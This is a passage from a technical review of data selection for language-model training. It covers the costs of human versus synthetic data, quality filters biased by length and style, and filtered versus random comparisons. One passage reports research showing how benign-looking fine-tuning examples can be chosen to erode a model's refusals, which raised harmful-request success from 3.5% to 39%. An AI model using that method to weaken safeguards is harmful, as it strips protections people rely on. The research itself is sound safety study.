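Synthetic data produced most of its gain within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. For one model, the helpfulness win rate fell at the highest synthetic budget. Human data had little effect on helpfulness at those prices. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 human pairs, it overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summarisation. Small human sets could also make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B's summarisation win rate fell from 0.41 before training to 0.20 with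 230 human pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

An equal-dollar comparison doesn't show that a synthetic pair is as good as a human one, because for helpfulness the synthetic arm has over a hundred times as many pairs. For summarisation, price can't fully explain the synthetic arm's advantage. Most of its gain came from the first $100, or about 5,200 pairs, and 10,000 human pairs still fell short of the best synthetic result.

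The synthetic arms might also benefit from a preference that language models share, since one model labelled the training pairs and another judged the results. Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge against two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with them 66% to 78% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summarisation ones. The judge therefore agrees with each person about as often as they agree with each other, though 50 comparisons are too few to rule out a modest bias.

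Anyone who splits a budget between the two sources should convert dollars into examples first. If a share α of the money goes to human data, the ratio of examples is

*n*(human) / *n*(synthetic) = α/(1 − α) × *c*(synthetic)/*c*(human),

where *c* is the cost of one pair. With a cost ratio of about 1 to 130, spending 90% of the money on human data still gives 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. The two sources reach rough parity only when 99% goes to human data. Banerjee and colleagues tried splits from 95% to 99% at $13,000, and on average almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two pure sources.

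Results at equal cost also depend on current prices. A cheaper generator or a more expensive annotator would change the size of every arm without changing the effect of training on a single pair. The study's budget covers only the data and omits the higher cost of training on the arm with a hundred times as many pairs.

### A fixed number of pretraining tokens

Pretraining studies usually hold tokens equal, since the length of the run is the main expense. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text. It rewrote web pages as clearer prose or as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters from outlines based on web text. The arms trained on web text alone, on synthetic text alone, or on mixtures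 with one-third or two-thirds synthetic text. For each mixture, the researchers fitted the loss on held-out text to the curve

*L*(*D*) = *B*/*D*^β + *E*.

*D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and *B* and β determine how high the loss curve starts and how fast it falls. A comparison at one value of *D* gives only one point on each curve, and two curves can cross.

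Rewritten text alone lowered the loss no faster than web text, but at larger data budgets a mixture with one-third rewritten text reached the same loss as web text five to ten times faster. The effect of textbook text depended even more on the amount of data. A one-third mixture was worse than web text up to about 20 billion tokens and better after that, while a two-thirds mixture stayed worse. Researchers who ran the ablation with 10 billion tokens would have rejected a dataset that helps at 50 billion. In a finer search over mixtures, the best share of textbook text was often below 5% for small models and small budgets, while the best share of web pages rewritten as clearer prose was about 30% across model sizes and budgets.

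Holding training tokens equal ignores the compute used to write the synthetic ones. By the usual approximation, a model performs about two operations per parameter to process or produce a token, and about six to train on one. Training a 1-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 6 billion operations per token. A 7-billion-parameter model uses about 28 billion to read a token of the original page and write a token of the new one. If a third of the training tokens are synthetic, each training token takes on average about two and a half times as much compute as a token of plain web text. The five- to tenfold speed-up then shrinks to roughly two- to fourfold if the developer uses the rewritten text only once. Rewriting accounts for a smaller share of the total compute if the developer reuses the text for later models or trains a much larger model on it.

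Kang and colleagues also tested whether a larger generator would produce better text. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version gave no further improvement. All of these results concern prediction of ordinary text. The benefit of a set of safety documents might change differently with the amount of data, so a developer could miss it by testing with too little data or find a benefit that would disappear in a longer run.

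### Share of the mixture or number of examples

Two arms can have the same number of synthetic examples but different shares of them in the mixture, and in a factorial study of image generators the share mattered more. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on sets with different numbers of unsafe images, then tested it mostly with prompts designed to elicit such images. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when they made up 1.2% of 8 million training images, and to 26.2% when they made up 9.6% of 1 million. When the share stayed at 1.2% but the number of unsafe images fell to 12,000, the rate was 21.5%, not significantly different from 20.6%. All these runs had 100,000 steps, so the model in the 9.6% arm also saw each unsafe image about eight times as often as the model trained on the larger set. To separate share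 from total exposure, the researchers trained on a set with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Doubling the exposure this way raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share at the original length added 1.6 points. Other factors also mattered, since a set of only 100,000 images with the same 1.2% share gave 23.5%, and a model trained on no unsafe images still produced 16.6%. Image generators may differ from language models here, but the invented example has the same ambiguity. Safety conversations make up 14% of the filtered arm and 29% of the arm with all 20,000, so the second arm's lower misalignment rate might come from the larger share, the larger number or both.

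### Why the best filter depends on the length of training

A strict filter leaves few conversations, so a long training run has to repeat them. If the pool has *P* conversations, the filter keeps a share *k*, and the model processes *T* conversations in total, then it trains on each kept conversation *T*/(*kP*) times, so halving *k* doubles the repetition. A stricter filter makes the first pass more valuable, but the model learns less from each later pass.

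A simple calculation shows how the best threshold changes. Suppose an average conversation is worth 1 unit the first time the model trains on it, the best 40% are worth 1.5 units on average, and the best 10% are worth 2. Each further pass is worth half as much as the one before. The table gives the total value of the extra training for three thresholds.

| Length of extra training | Keep all 20,000 | Keep the best 8,000 | Keep the best 2,000 |
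|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 80 steps | 8,000 | 12,000 | 7,500 |
| 200 steps | 20,000 | 19,500 | 8,000 |
| 400 steps | 30,000 | 23,250 | 8,000 |

For a run of 20 steps, the strictest filter is best because the model never sees a conversation twice. At 80 steps, the model sees each of the best 2,000 conversations four times, and the moderate filter does better. From 200 steps on, using no filter is best. The halving is an assumption, and a slower decline would favour strict filters for longer. The rate of decline also varies between models, as it did between the two patent classifiers.

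Pretraining researchers have built this idea into scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and amount of data. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* that Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) replaced the actual amount of data and model size with "effective" values to account for repeated passes over the data. Goyal and colleagues (2024) expressed the rate at which loss falls with more data in terms of the data's utility. Their paper's title includes the claim that data curation "cannot be compute agnostic", so a developer needs to know how long training will be before choosing a filter.

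Ardalani and colleagues have since found that a change in effective data is too simple a description of what filters do. They made 23 versions of a web corpus by filtering, removing duplicates and rewriting, and trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. For each version they fitted a scaling law of the form

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters. The treatment of the text changed all five constants, sometimes in opposing directions. For the least filtered version in one series, *B* was 1,537 and β was 0.23. After the researchers had removed offensive pages, badly formatted pages and pages with few important links to them, *B* was 210 and β was 0.16. The smaller *B* gives the heavily filtered text a lower loss at the start, and the smaller β means that its loss falls more slowly as data are added.

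With these rounded values, the lightly filtered text would overtake at around 2 trillion tokens. This estimate is very rough, because it is ten times the longest run in the study and a difference of 0.01 in either exponent would shift the crossing several-fold or more. But Ardalani and colleagues often saw such crossings. They also found that the best version of the text depended on whether model size, data or computation was the limiting resource. They recommend comparing filters near the scale at which a developer will use them.

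A small pilot can therefore lead a laboratory to choose too strict a filter. In the simple model above, a laboratory that sets its threshold in an 80-step pilot would keep the best 8,000 conversations. If it then trained on them for 400 steps, it would get 23,250 units of value, compared with 30,000 from the unfiltered pool.

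## How a quality score selects for more than quality

The pilot calculation assumed that the 8,000 highest-scoring conversations are worth more than average ones. They may be, but a judge's score also varies with features such as length, topic and layout, so a filter that keeps high-scoring conversations selects for those features too.

### A simple model of selection

Suppose each conversation's score is the sum of three parts,

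*S* = *Q* + *L* + *N*.

*Q* is the conversation's quality, meaning how much it would help in training. *L* is the effect of length on the score. *N* is noise, which would take a new value if the judge scored the same conversation again. We assume the parts are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so their sum, *S*, has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73.

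When a laboratory keeps the top share *k* of a normally distributed score, the mean of the kept part exceeds the overall mean by

*i* = φ(*z*)/*k*

standard deviations. Here *z* is the cutoff, also in standard deviations, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For the top 20%, *z* is 0.84, φ(*z*) is 0.28 and *i* is 1.40. The mean score therefore rises by 1.40 × 1.73, or about 2.42.

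The three parts enter the score in the same way, so each accounts for a third of the rise, or 0.81. If the parts had different variances, each would contribute in proportion to its variance. For example, if length had twice the standard deviation of the other two, it would account for two-thirds of the rise, and quality would increase by only 0.57.

| Share kept | Rise in mean score | Rise in quality | Rise in length | Rise in quality with a perfect score |
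|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 2.42 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 3.04 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.75 |

At every threshold, filtering by this score gives 58% of the quality gain that filtering by a perfect score would. A stricter filter selects better conversations, but it also increases the selection for length.

Part of the gain is noise, because a conversation that happened to get a generous score is more likely to pass the filter. The noise among the kept conversations therefore averages 0.81 instead of 0. If the judge scores the same conversations again, the new noise averages 0 and the gain in mean score drops from 2.42 to 1.62. A higher mean score alone is weak evidence that filtering improved quality, since even a score made entirely of noise would rise. Rescoring doesn't remove the effect of length, because length will affect the same judge's scores in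 the same way.

How much of a real score is noise depends on what the judge is given to grade with. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times. Repeated gradings were identical 73% of the time, and the typical variation was 0.05 of full marks. But most of the questions came with marking criteria, an official answer or both. When Lin removed the criteria and official answers from twelve questions, reliability (the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers) fell from 0.880 to 0.628. Removing only the criteria made no measurable difference. Conversations about ethical dilemmas have no official answers, so the lower figure is probably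 the better guide to a safety filter's reliability.

In the simple model, reliability is two-thirds if every judge responds to length in the same way. This is close to Lin's lower figure, but half of the reliable variance comes from length. Agreement between judges therefore shows only that they respond to the same features.

Noise also matters more when the conversations are similar in quality. On six questions without published marking criteria, mostly essays or other free writing, the judges gave nearly every answer the same mark, and reliability was only 0.466. They disagreed about as much as on most other questions, but reliability was lower because the marks varied less from answer to answer. A pool of conversations written by one model from one set of instructions may be just as uniform. However, six questions is a small sample, and because no human marked the essays, it is unclear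 whether they were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

### Length and layout

The reward model in Kessler and colleagues' experiment scored longer responses higher, and judge models often do the same. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) tested length alone as a selection rule by keeping the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 synthetic instructions and responses. A model trained on these examples had a higher win rate than models trained on 1,000 Alpaca examples that a language model had rated highly (AlpaGasus-1k) or on a small human-curated set (LIMA-1k).

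A judge's preference for long answers could explain this result by itself, since training on long responses teaches a model to write them. The paper argues that length can't be the whole reason for the model's higher win rate, because its answers were about as long as those of the LIMA-trained model. That argument doesn't apply to the comparison with AlpaGasus, whose model wrote shorter answers. Even so, later studies can use the longest examples from the same pool as an easy control. If a judge's selection can't beat them, there is little evidence that the judge added anything.

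Later work on Alpaca suggests that the longest examples may be a poor choice for safety. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, looked for harmless examples that weaken a model's refusals. They first found the layer that most influences refusals. At that layer, they recorded the model's representations of harmful requests paired with refusals, and of the same requests paired with compliant answers. They then ranked the Alpaca examples by how much closer their representations were to the compliant pairs than to the refusals.

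Before this training, harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 3.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 39% after training on the 1,000 top-ranked examples and to 18.5% after training on 1,000 random ones. The top-ranked examples were often lists and unusually long. Depending on the model that produced the ranking, 516 to 872 of them gave a point-by-point answer, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 examples. Their responses averaged 333 to 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset.

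Li and colleagues suggest that models usually refuse in a few words, and that training on long, structured answers disrupts this pattern. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The ranking measures distance from refusals, which are mostly short, so it may favour long answers for that reason alone. A thousand top-ranked examples also contain about two and a half times as many response tokens as a thousand random ones, so the model had more training signal. Still, if a judge gives higher scores to long, well-organised lists, filtering by those scores could raise a dataset's average quality score and make the resulting model less safe.

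Not every scorer favours long text. In *MIRA*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) plotted the scores of several filters against the length of documents and conversations for midtraining a coding model. Scores based on perplexity fell sharply as length increased. Scores from DSIR, an older method that compares word frequencies, also fell sharply for very long records. DataMan, a language model trained to rate quality, was less sensitive to length but returned no score for the longest records because they exceeded its input limit. Many of these were records of AI agents at work, so a filter based on DataMan could lose most of that material without scoring it.

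### Difficulty and coverage

Hard requests tend to get worse answers, so a filter for good answers also removes hard requests. Suppose half of the laboratory's pool is flagrant requests, which the assistant can refuse in a sentence, and the other half is dilemmas with no obvious answer. Scores vary equally within each half, but the dilemmas average one standard deviation lower. Keeping the top 40% of the pool then retains 58% of the flagrant requests and 22% of the dilemmas, so the dilemmas' share falls from 50% to 27%. Keeping only the top 20% lowers their share to 18%. The trained model would get less practice with cases where refusing outright is the wrong response.

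But dropping hard examples can also help. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of preference pairs for direct preference optimization by training models on half of the data and calculating the loss on the other half. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs, even though this meant fewer training steps. Wrong labels didn't seem to be the main reason, since reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't improve the models.

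The best share of pairs to keep also depended on the model. In a comparison of three sizes of Qwen-2.5, it rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A "quality" filter could therefore appear to work in an ablation on a small model because it removed examples that were too hard for that model, even though a larger model might have benefited from them. Gao and colleagues measured general answer quality with a reward model, so their result may not carry over to safety.

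Filters that compare text with examples of good writing have a similar effect on subject and style. The developers of GPT-3 and PaLM trained a classifier to distinguish formal text, such as books and Wikipedia, from the rest of the web, and kept pages that resembled the formal text. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023) that the highest scores go to the pages most typical of formal text, so the selection can lack diversity. To counter this, the developers added random noise to the cutoff, but it was unclear how much to add.

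Xie and colleagues proposed DSIR as an alternative. It counts single words and pairs of adjacent words in the target text and in the raw pool, then gives each document a weight

*w* = *p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*),

where *z* stands for the document's word counts, *p* is their estimated probability in the target and *q* their probability in the pool. DSIR then draws documents at random in proportion to their weights. Typical documents have the best chance, but unusual ones still get in.

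Xie and colleagues compared small models trained on 51.2 million selected examples. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the model trained on documents drawn at random in proportion to their weights scored 82.3, while the model trained on the documents with the highest weights scored 81.4. The classifier with a noisy cutoff gave 79.9, slightly below the 80.3 for unweighted random selection. The researchers suggest one reason is that the raw collection had already been through a filter of the same kind.

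The choice of target matters even more. In another experiment, they selected data to resemble one task and tested the model on a different one. The worst choice of target for each task lowered scores by an average of 6% compared with data selected for the task itself. This kind of quality score measures resemblance to a chosen example of good text, and the right example depends on what the model is for.

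Wang and colleagues show how losing coverage can hurt performance by changing only the cutoff and keeping the quality scores the same. They scored text from 21 sources, then kept 25 billion tokens using either one cutoff for everything or a separate cutoff for each of five groups of similar sources. A single cutoff removes the most text from sources with low average scores, which may simply contain a different kind of text. The single cutoff led to an average of 61.8 on coding benchmarks, compared with 64.2 for the group cutoffs and 63.2 for a random selection of equal size. Most of the gap between the two cutoff methods came from programming in several languages and repairing real software, and they scored almost the same on database queries. The results have no error bars, so the group cutoffs' one-point lead over random selection is weak evidence that the scores themselves help.

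### Related models as writer, filter and evaluator

A judge model may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own style. Earlier studies that Lin cites found that models favoured text they had generated themselves. This is a particular problem if one family of models writes the training data, filters it and evaluates the result.

Suppose the score in the simple model contains *H*, resemblance to the family's house style, in place of length. Keeping the top 20% raises quality and house style by 0.81 each. If the trained model acquires both in full and the evaluator gives them equal weight, the measured improvement is 1.62, twice the real improvement in quality. A random same-size control doesn't correct this, because the random arm contains less of the style that the evaluator favors. Researchers call this contamination preference leakage.

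In a safety test, style can't affect the result if a program checks whether the model deleted a file or sent an email, but it might if a judge model decides whether an answer is harmful. The judge might rate an answer less harshly because it contains familiar phrasing and the usual caveats. The laboratory can check for this by having people, or a model from another developer, re-evaluate a sample of answers from each arm without knowing which arm they came from.

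Lin looked for a tendency among judges to prefer answers from their own model family and didn't find one. The GPT judges gave the GPT answers an average of 0.874 and the Claude answers 0.886, while the Claude judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864. Both families scored the Claude answers slightly higher, but the gap was smaller among the Claude judges. Most of these judges had official answers or detailed criteria to work from, though, which leave less room for taste than rating an open-ended conversation. The study also had only one model per family as the main judge and writer, so it can't rule out the bias in general.

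### Length and completeness

A longer answer may deserve its higher score because it covers more of what the user needs. In Lin's study, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. Comparing the writers suggests that this is not simply a bias towards length. Claude answers averaged about 520 characters and GPT answers about 230, yet their average scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868). With both writers at high effort, the GPT answers were less than half as long as the Claude answers and scored 0.055 higher.

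Lin concludes that the judges rewarded completeness. Within one question, an answer that meets more of the criteria is usually longer, but one writer can be wordier than another without covering more. This is plausible, but it assumes the two families' answers were equally good. If the Claude answers were slightly worse and the judges gave them credit for length, the two effects would cancel out and the averages would look the same. The study had no human marks, which could have settled this.

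In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments and deliberately varied the length of the answers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, with instructions on qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. Practising lawyers then compared the responses in pairs. They chose the response of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but that response was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs.

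To separate the two, the researchers kept each top-level response and generated a new version of the weaker one with the length difference reversed. For example, if the weaker response had been 400 words shorter than the top-level one, the new version was about 400 words longer. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these pairs. The share of choices for the top-level response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now preferred the response that was supposed to be worse.

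Yang and colleagues estimate the contribution of length with a simple model. Let *q* be the advantage that comes from quality and *l* the advantage that comes from being longer. Then

*p*(before) = 0.5 + *q* + *l* and *p*(after) = 0.5 + *q* − *l*.

Half of the 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points, is therefore due to length. Length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 94%), and the remaining 7.0 points of that advantage are due to quality.

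The researchers don't claim that this 66% is bias. A longer response has room for more analysis, so the new versions may also have been better. In the original pairs, the size of the gap in length had little effect. Lawyers chose the intended winner 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If they had been rewarding length alone, a bigger gap would probably have mattered more.

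A detailed marking scheme doesn't reliably solve this problem. When the lawyers scored responses against expert-written criteria instead of comparing them directly, their scores agreed with the intended order only 54.2% of the time. GPT-5.4, using the same criteria, agreed 42.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This was partly because the scheme subtracted points for faults, and these deductions offset the extra points that the better responses earned. Since the better responses were also longer, a filter based on such a scheme could favour short ones. Lin's marking schemes worked much better, probably because they contained official answers to check against.

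### Checks on a filter

To find out how much of its filter's benefit comes from length, the laboratory can draw a random control that matches the filtered set in length. It sorts the pool into bins by length and randomly draws as many conversations from each bin as the filter kept from that bin. In the invented example, the numbers might be as follows.

| Length of conversation | Pool | Filtered set | Plain random draw | Matched random draw |
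|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (average 300 tokens) | 10,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Medium (average 500 tokens) | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Long (average 900 tokens) | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Average length | 500 tokens | 650 tokens | 500 tokens | 650 tokens |

The matched draw has the same number of conversations and tokens as the filtered set; neither of the earlier random draws matched both. If the laboratory also sorts the pool by topic, so that each bin holds conversations of similar length about the same subject, lost topic coverage can't explain a difference either.

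Suppose the model trained on the matched draw has a misalignment rate of 10.5%, compared with 12% for the plain random draw and 10% for the filtered set. Then 1.5 points of the filter's 2-point improvement are associated with length and topic, and the other half point comes from something else in the score. That half point is hard to measure, because reducing the standard error of the difference to a quarter of a point would take about 30,000 test scenarios per arm. The matched draw also has an expected overlap of 55% with the filtered set, compared with 40% for a plain random draw, because the filter kept 80% of the long conversations. This overlap shrinks any difference between the arms. Using more bins increases the overlap, since some bins will contain hardly any rejected conversations to draw from.

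Matching the control on length also removes any real difference in completeness that comes with length. The plain random control therefore measures the benefit of everything the filter selects, while the control matched on length and topic measures the benefit that remains once those are equal. A laboratory needs both results before it can credit the judge with recognising good conversations.

The laboratory could also change the filter to keep the highest-scoring 20% within each length bin. In the simple model, only quality and noise then determine which conversations pass, and quality rises by 0.99 instead of 0.81. If length is only padding, this is an improvement. But if length reflects completeness, and completeness is worth as much as the rest of quality, the original filter raises total value by 1.62 and the new one by only 0.99. The only way to find out which filter is better is to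 train a model on each selection.

Adding a second judge helps most if its faults differ from the first's. If two judges respond to length in the same way and differ only in their noise, keeping the top 20% by average score raises quality by 0.89, compared with 0.81 for one judge, but it also raises length by 0.89. If the second judge ignores length and has a different, unrelated preference, quality rises by 0.99 and length by only 0.49. Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. In Lin's study, the average reliability was 0.923 for pairs of judges and 0.922 for all six.

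The laboratory can also use the second judge to audit a selection made with the first. In the simple model, the kept conversations show a gain of 2.42 on the first judge's original scores, 1.62 if the same judge scores them again, and 0.81 if a judge that ignores length scores them. The drop from 2.42 to 1.62 is due to luck in the original scores, and the drop from 1.62 to 0.81 is due to the effect of length on the first judge's scores.

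Finally, a study should report what its filter discarded, including the lengths, topics and layout of the rejected conversations and some examples. The kept conversations alone can mislead. In the simple model, quality and length are unrelated in the pool but have a correlation of −0.35 among the top 20%, because a short conversation can pass only if its quality or luck is unusually high. A reader who saw only the kept set would find that shorter conversations were better and might conclude that the judge did not favor long ones. The invented laboratory's full table shows that its judge kept 80% of the long conversations and 20% of the short ones.

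## Filtered data against random data of the same size

The invented laboratory's filter beat a random draw of the same size by 2 percentage points. Researchers have run this comparison on real fine-tuning data, though mostly to improve general helpfulness and reasoning, not safety. Their results conflict. A filter that beats random selection on one dataset often does worse than random selection on another, and researchers in many of the studies trained too few models to tell a small gain from chance.

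### An early gain from a model's ratings

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every response in Alpaca from 0 to 5. A correct translation of "bonne chance" got 5, and an empty response to a request for a company logo got 2. The researchers kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned two sizes of LLaMA, an early open model family from Meta, on them. They trained the control models on a random sample of the same size with the same settings.

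GPT-4 compared the models' answers to prompts from four test sets, judging each pair in both orders, and rated the models trained on filtered data clearly higher. The gains were smaller on the standard benchmarks BBH (hard reasoning tasks), DROP (reading comprehension), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and MMLU (about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects).

| Benchmark | 7B, random | 7B, filtered | 7B, all 52,002 | 13B, random | 13B, filtered | 13B, all 52,002 |
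|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| DROP | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| HumanEval | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| MMLU | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 47.9 |

The filtered model wins all eight same-size comparisons. It also wins all eight in a second experiment on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 human-written examples of which the filter kept 2,996. But these sixteen results come from only four pairs of models, and the paper doesn't state how many random draws were made. If both model sizes used the same random draw from each dataset, there are only two independent comparisons.

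The individual gaps are also small. On HumanEval, the 7B model's gain over random data is a single problem. On MMLU, the standard error due to the choice of questions is about 0.6 points, so that choice alone is unlikely to explain the 7B model's gain of 1.85 points, but the random draw of data or the training seed still could.

Three people also compared answers to 160 prompts from the filtered 13B model and the 13B model trained on all of Alpaca. The filtered model had 63 wins, 33 losses and 64 ties. Because neither model was trained on a random subset, this result doesn't show that selecting examples by rating works better than selecting them at random.

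The filter also removed 88% of the examples that mentioned a common programming language, compared with 82% of the whole pool. It kept 85 of these examples, while a random draw of the same size would have kept about 127. Chen and colleagues say this is why the filtered model did no better than full Alpaca on coding prompts.

### The same rules on other pools

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested whether such gains carry over to other datasets. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from each of four pools: Alpaca, Dolly, FLAN (88,000 examples, mostly converted from older language tasks) and Evol-Instruct (196,000 examples that ChatGPT made by modifying simpler instructions). They drew three random sets for comparison and tried four selection rules. One used a GPT model's rating, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and another used response length.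 A third, DEITA, trains its own scorer and then skips candidates too similar to examples already chosen.

The remaining rule, called Cherry, uses a measure named instruction-following difficulty (IFD). For an instruction *Q* and a response *A*,

IFD(*Q*, *A*) = *s*(*A* | *Q*)/*s*(*A*),

where *s* is the model's average prediction loss per token of the response, with or without the instruction in its context. A high ratio means that the instruction barely helps the model predict the response. Cherry keeps the examples with the highest ratios.

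When a judge model compared answers, with a correction for length, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. Its lead shrank by nearly 15% between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. On Dolly, Cherry was the best rule at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. This reversal may be mostly chance, because any two sets of 10,000 from a pool of 15,000 share at least half of their examples, and a win rate near 50% on 300 test prompts has a standard error of about 3 points.

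The results depended as much on the test as on the selection rule. When Diddee and Ippolito measured only MMLU, random selection was the worst option on every pool, but it was competitive on a broader set of multiple-choice tests. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the answer that follows an instruction, training on the whole pool beat training on every subset.

Diddee and Ippolito also trained models on examples that none of the rules had chosen, and these models did worse than the others in most tests. This control resembles the rejected-data arm described earlier, which exaggerates a filter's value. The rules apparently selected useful examples, but a random sample already contained enough of them.

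Selection was expensive compared with fine-tuning on such small pools. The study estimated that fine-tuning on all of Alpaca cost about $16. Rating the pool with a GPT model cost $13, scoring it with DEITA cost $34, and scoring it with Cherry cost $111.

Diddee and Ippolito checked their replication by comparing their GPT-rated model's MMLU score, 35.2 with 1,000 examples, with a published score of 36.93 for 9,000. But 36.93 is the score of the model that Chen and colleagues trained on randomly selected data. Chen and colleagues' filtered model scored 38.78, which is 3.58 points above the replication. The difference in dataset size may explain this larger gap, but the check does not confirm that the replication worked as well as the original.

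### Pools of a million examples

Developers who fine-tune large models often choose from very large pools of data. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) selected 10,000 examples from each of two pools. One was OpenHermes, a collection of over a million mostly synthetic examples, and the other was about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a record of real exchanges with ChatGPT. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared six selection methods with five random draws from each pool.

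Four of the methods select for quality. LESS picks examples that would change the model in the same direction as training on a validation set would. IFD works as in Cherry, SelectIT uses the model's own ratings, and the cross-entropy method keeps the examples that the model finds hardest to predict. The other two select for diversity. DiverseEvol picks examples far from those it already has, and ZIP builds a set that compresses poorly because it contains little repetition.

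The table gives the average of six scores: BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU, and two from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. The row for the longest examples comes from a later experiment, in which the researchers grouped similar examples in each pool into clusters and took the longest from each cluster.

| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama-3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama-3 |
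|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of five draws | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Longest in each cluster | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| Entire pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

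If selection made no difference, each result would have a one-in-six chance of beating all five random draws and the same chance of falling below them all. The six methods have 24 results in total, so we would expect about four of each. Five results beat every random draw, which is close to the expected number, but 10 fell below every one, which is more than twice the expected number. Some of these methods therefore probably do worse than random selection.

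The four quality methods account for nine of the ten losses and only one win. The diversity methods have four wins and one loss. With Qwen2, DiverseEvol beat all five random draws on both pools, whether Xia and colleagues selected 10,000 or 50,000 examples. With Llama-3 on WildChat, it lost to all five at both sizes. The benefit of a diverse selection therefore seems to depend on the model. Choosing the data also took five to seven days on eight large GPUs.

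Some of the losses come from a single benchmark. With Qwen2 and OpenHermes, the cross-entropy method's model scored 55 on GSM8K, while the random arms scored 82 to 83. It was close to the random arms on the other benchmarks, so its average would also have been close to theirs with a similar GSM8K score.

Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality. As evidence, they used the quality methods to choose the best examples within each cluster instead of from the whole pool. On OpenHermes, this raised the cross-entropy method's average from 54.0 to 57.2 with Qwen2 and from 47.6 to 52.5 with Llama-3. Random draws still did better on average, at 58.1 and 53.0. Selecting within clusters makes the chosen set more like the pool, and therefore more like a random draw, so the improvement may only show that a harmful score does less damage when it has less influence on the selection.

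Xia and colleagues also did not test the kind of filter that had worked on Alpaca, in which an outside model rates the examples, because rating a million examples that way would have cost too much. They tested only methods in which the model scores its own training data, and they had to change some of these to fit the larger pools. For example, LESS normally selects data for a particular task, but here its validation set was 1,000 random examples from the pool. These results are weak evidence against filtering with a careful judge model, or against LESS when the developer has a specific goal.

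### Selecting for relevance

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* that having a specific goal made a large difference. They selected from the 5.8 million candidate examples for Tulu 2, an earlier version of the Tulu collection, and from a 200,000-example sample of them. Most of their experiments used Llama-2-7B. The scores for random selection are averages over three runs, each with a new draw, while every other method had one run.

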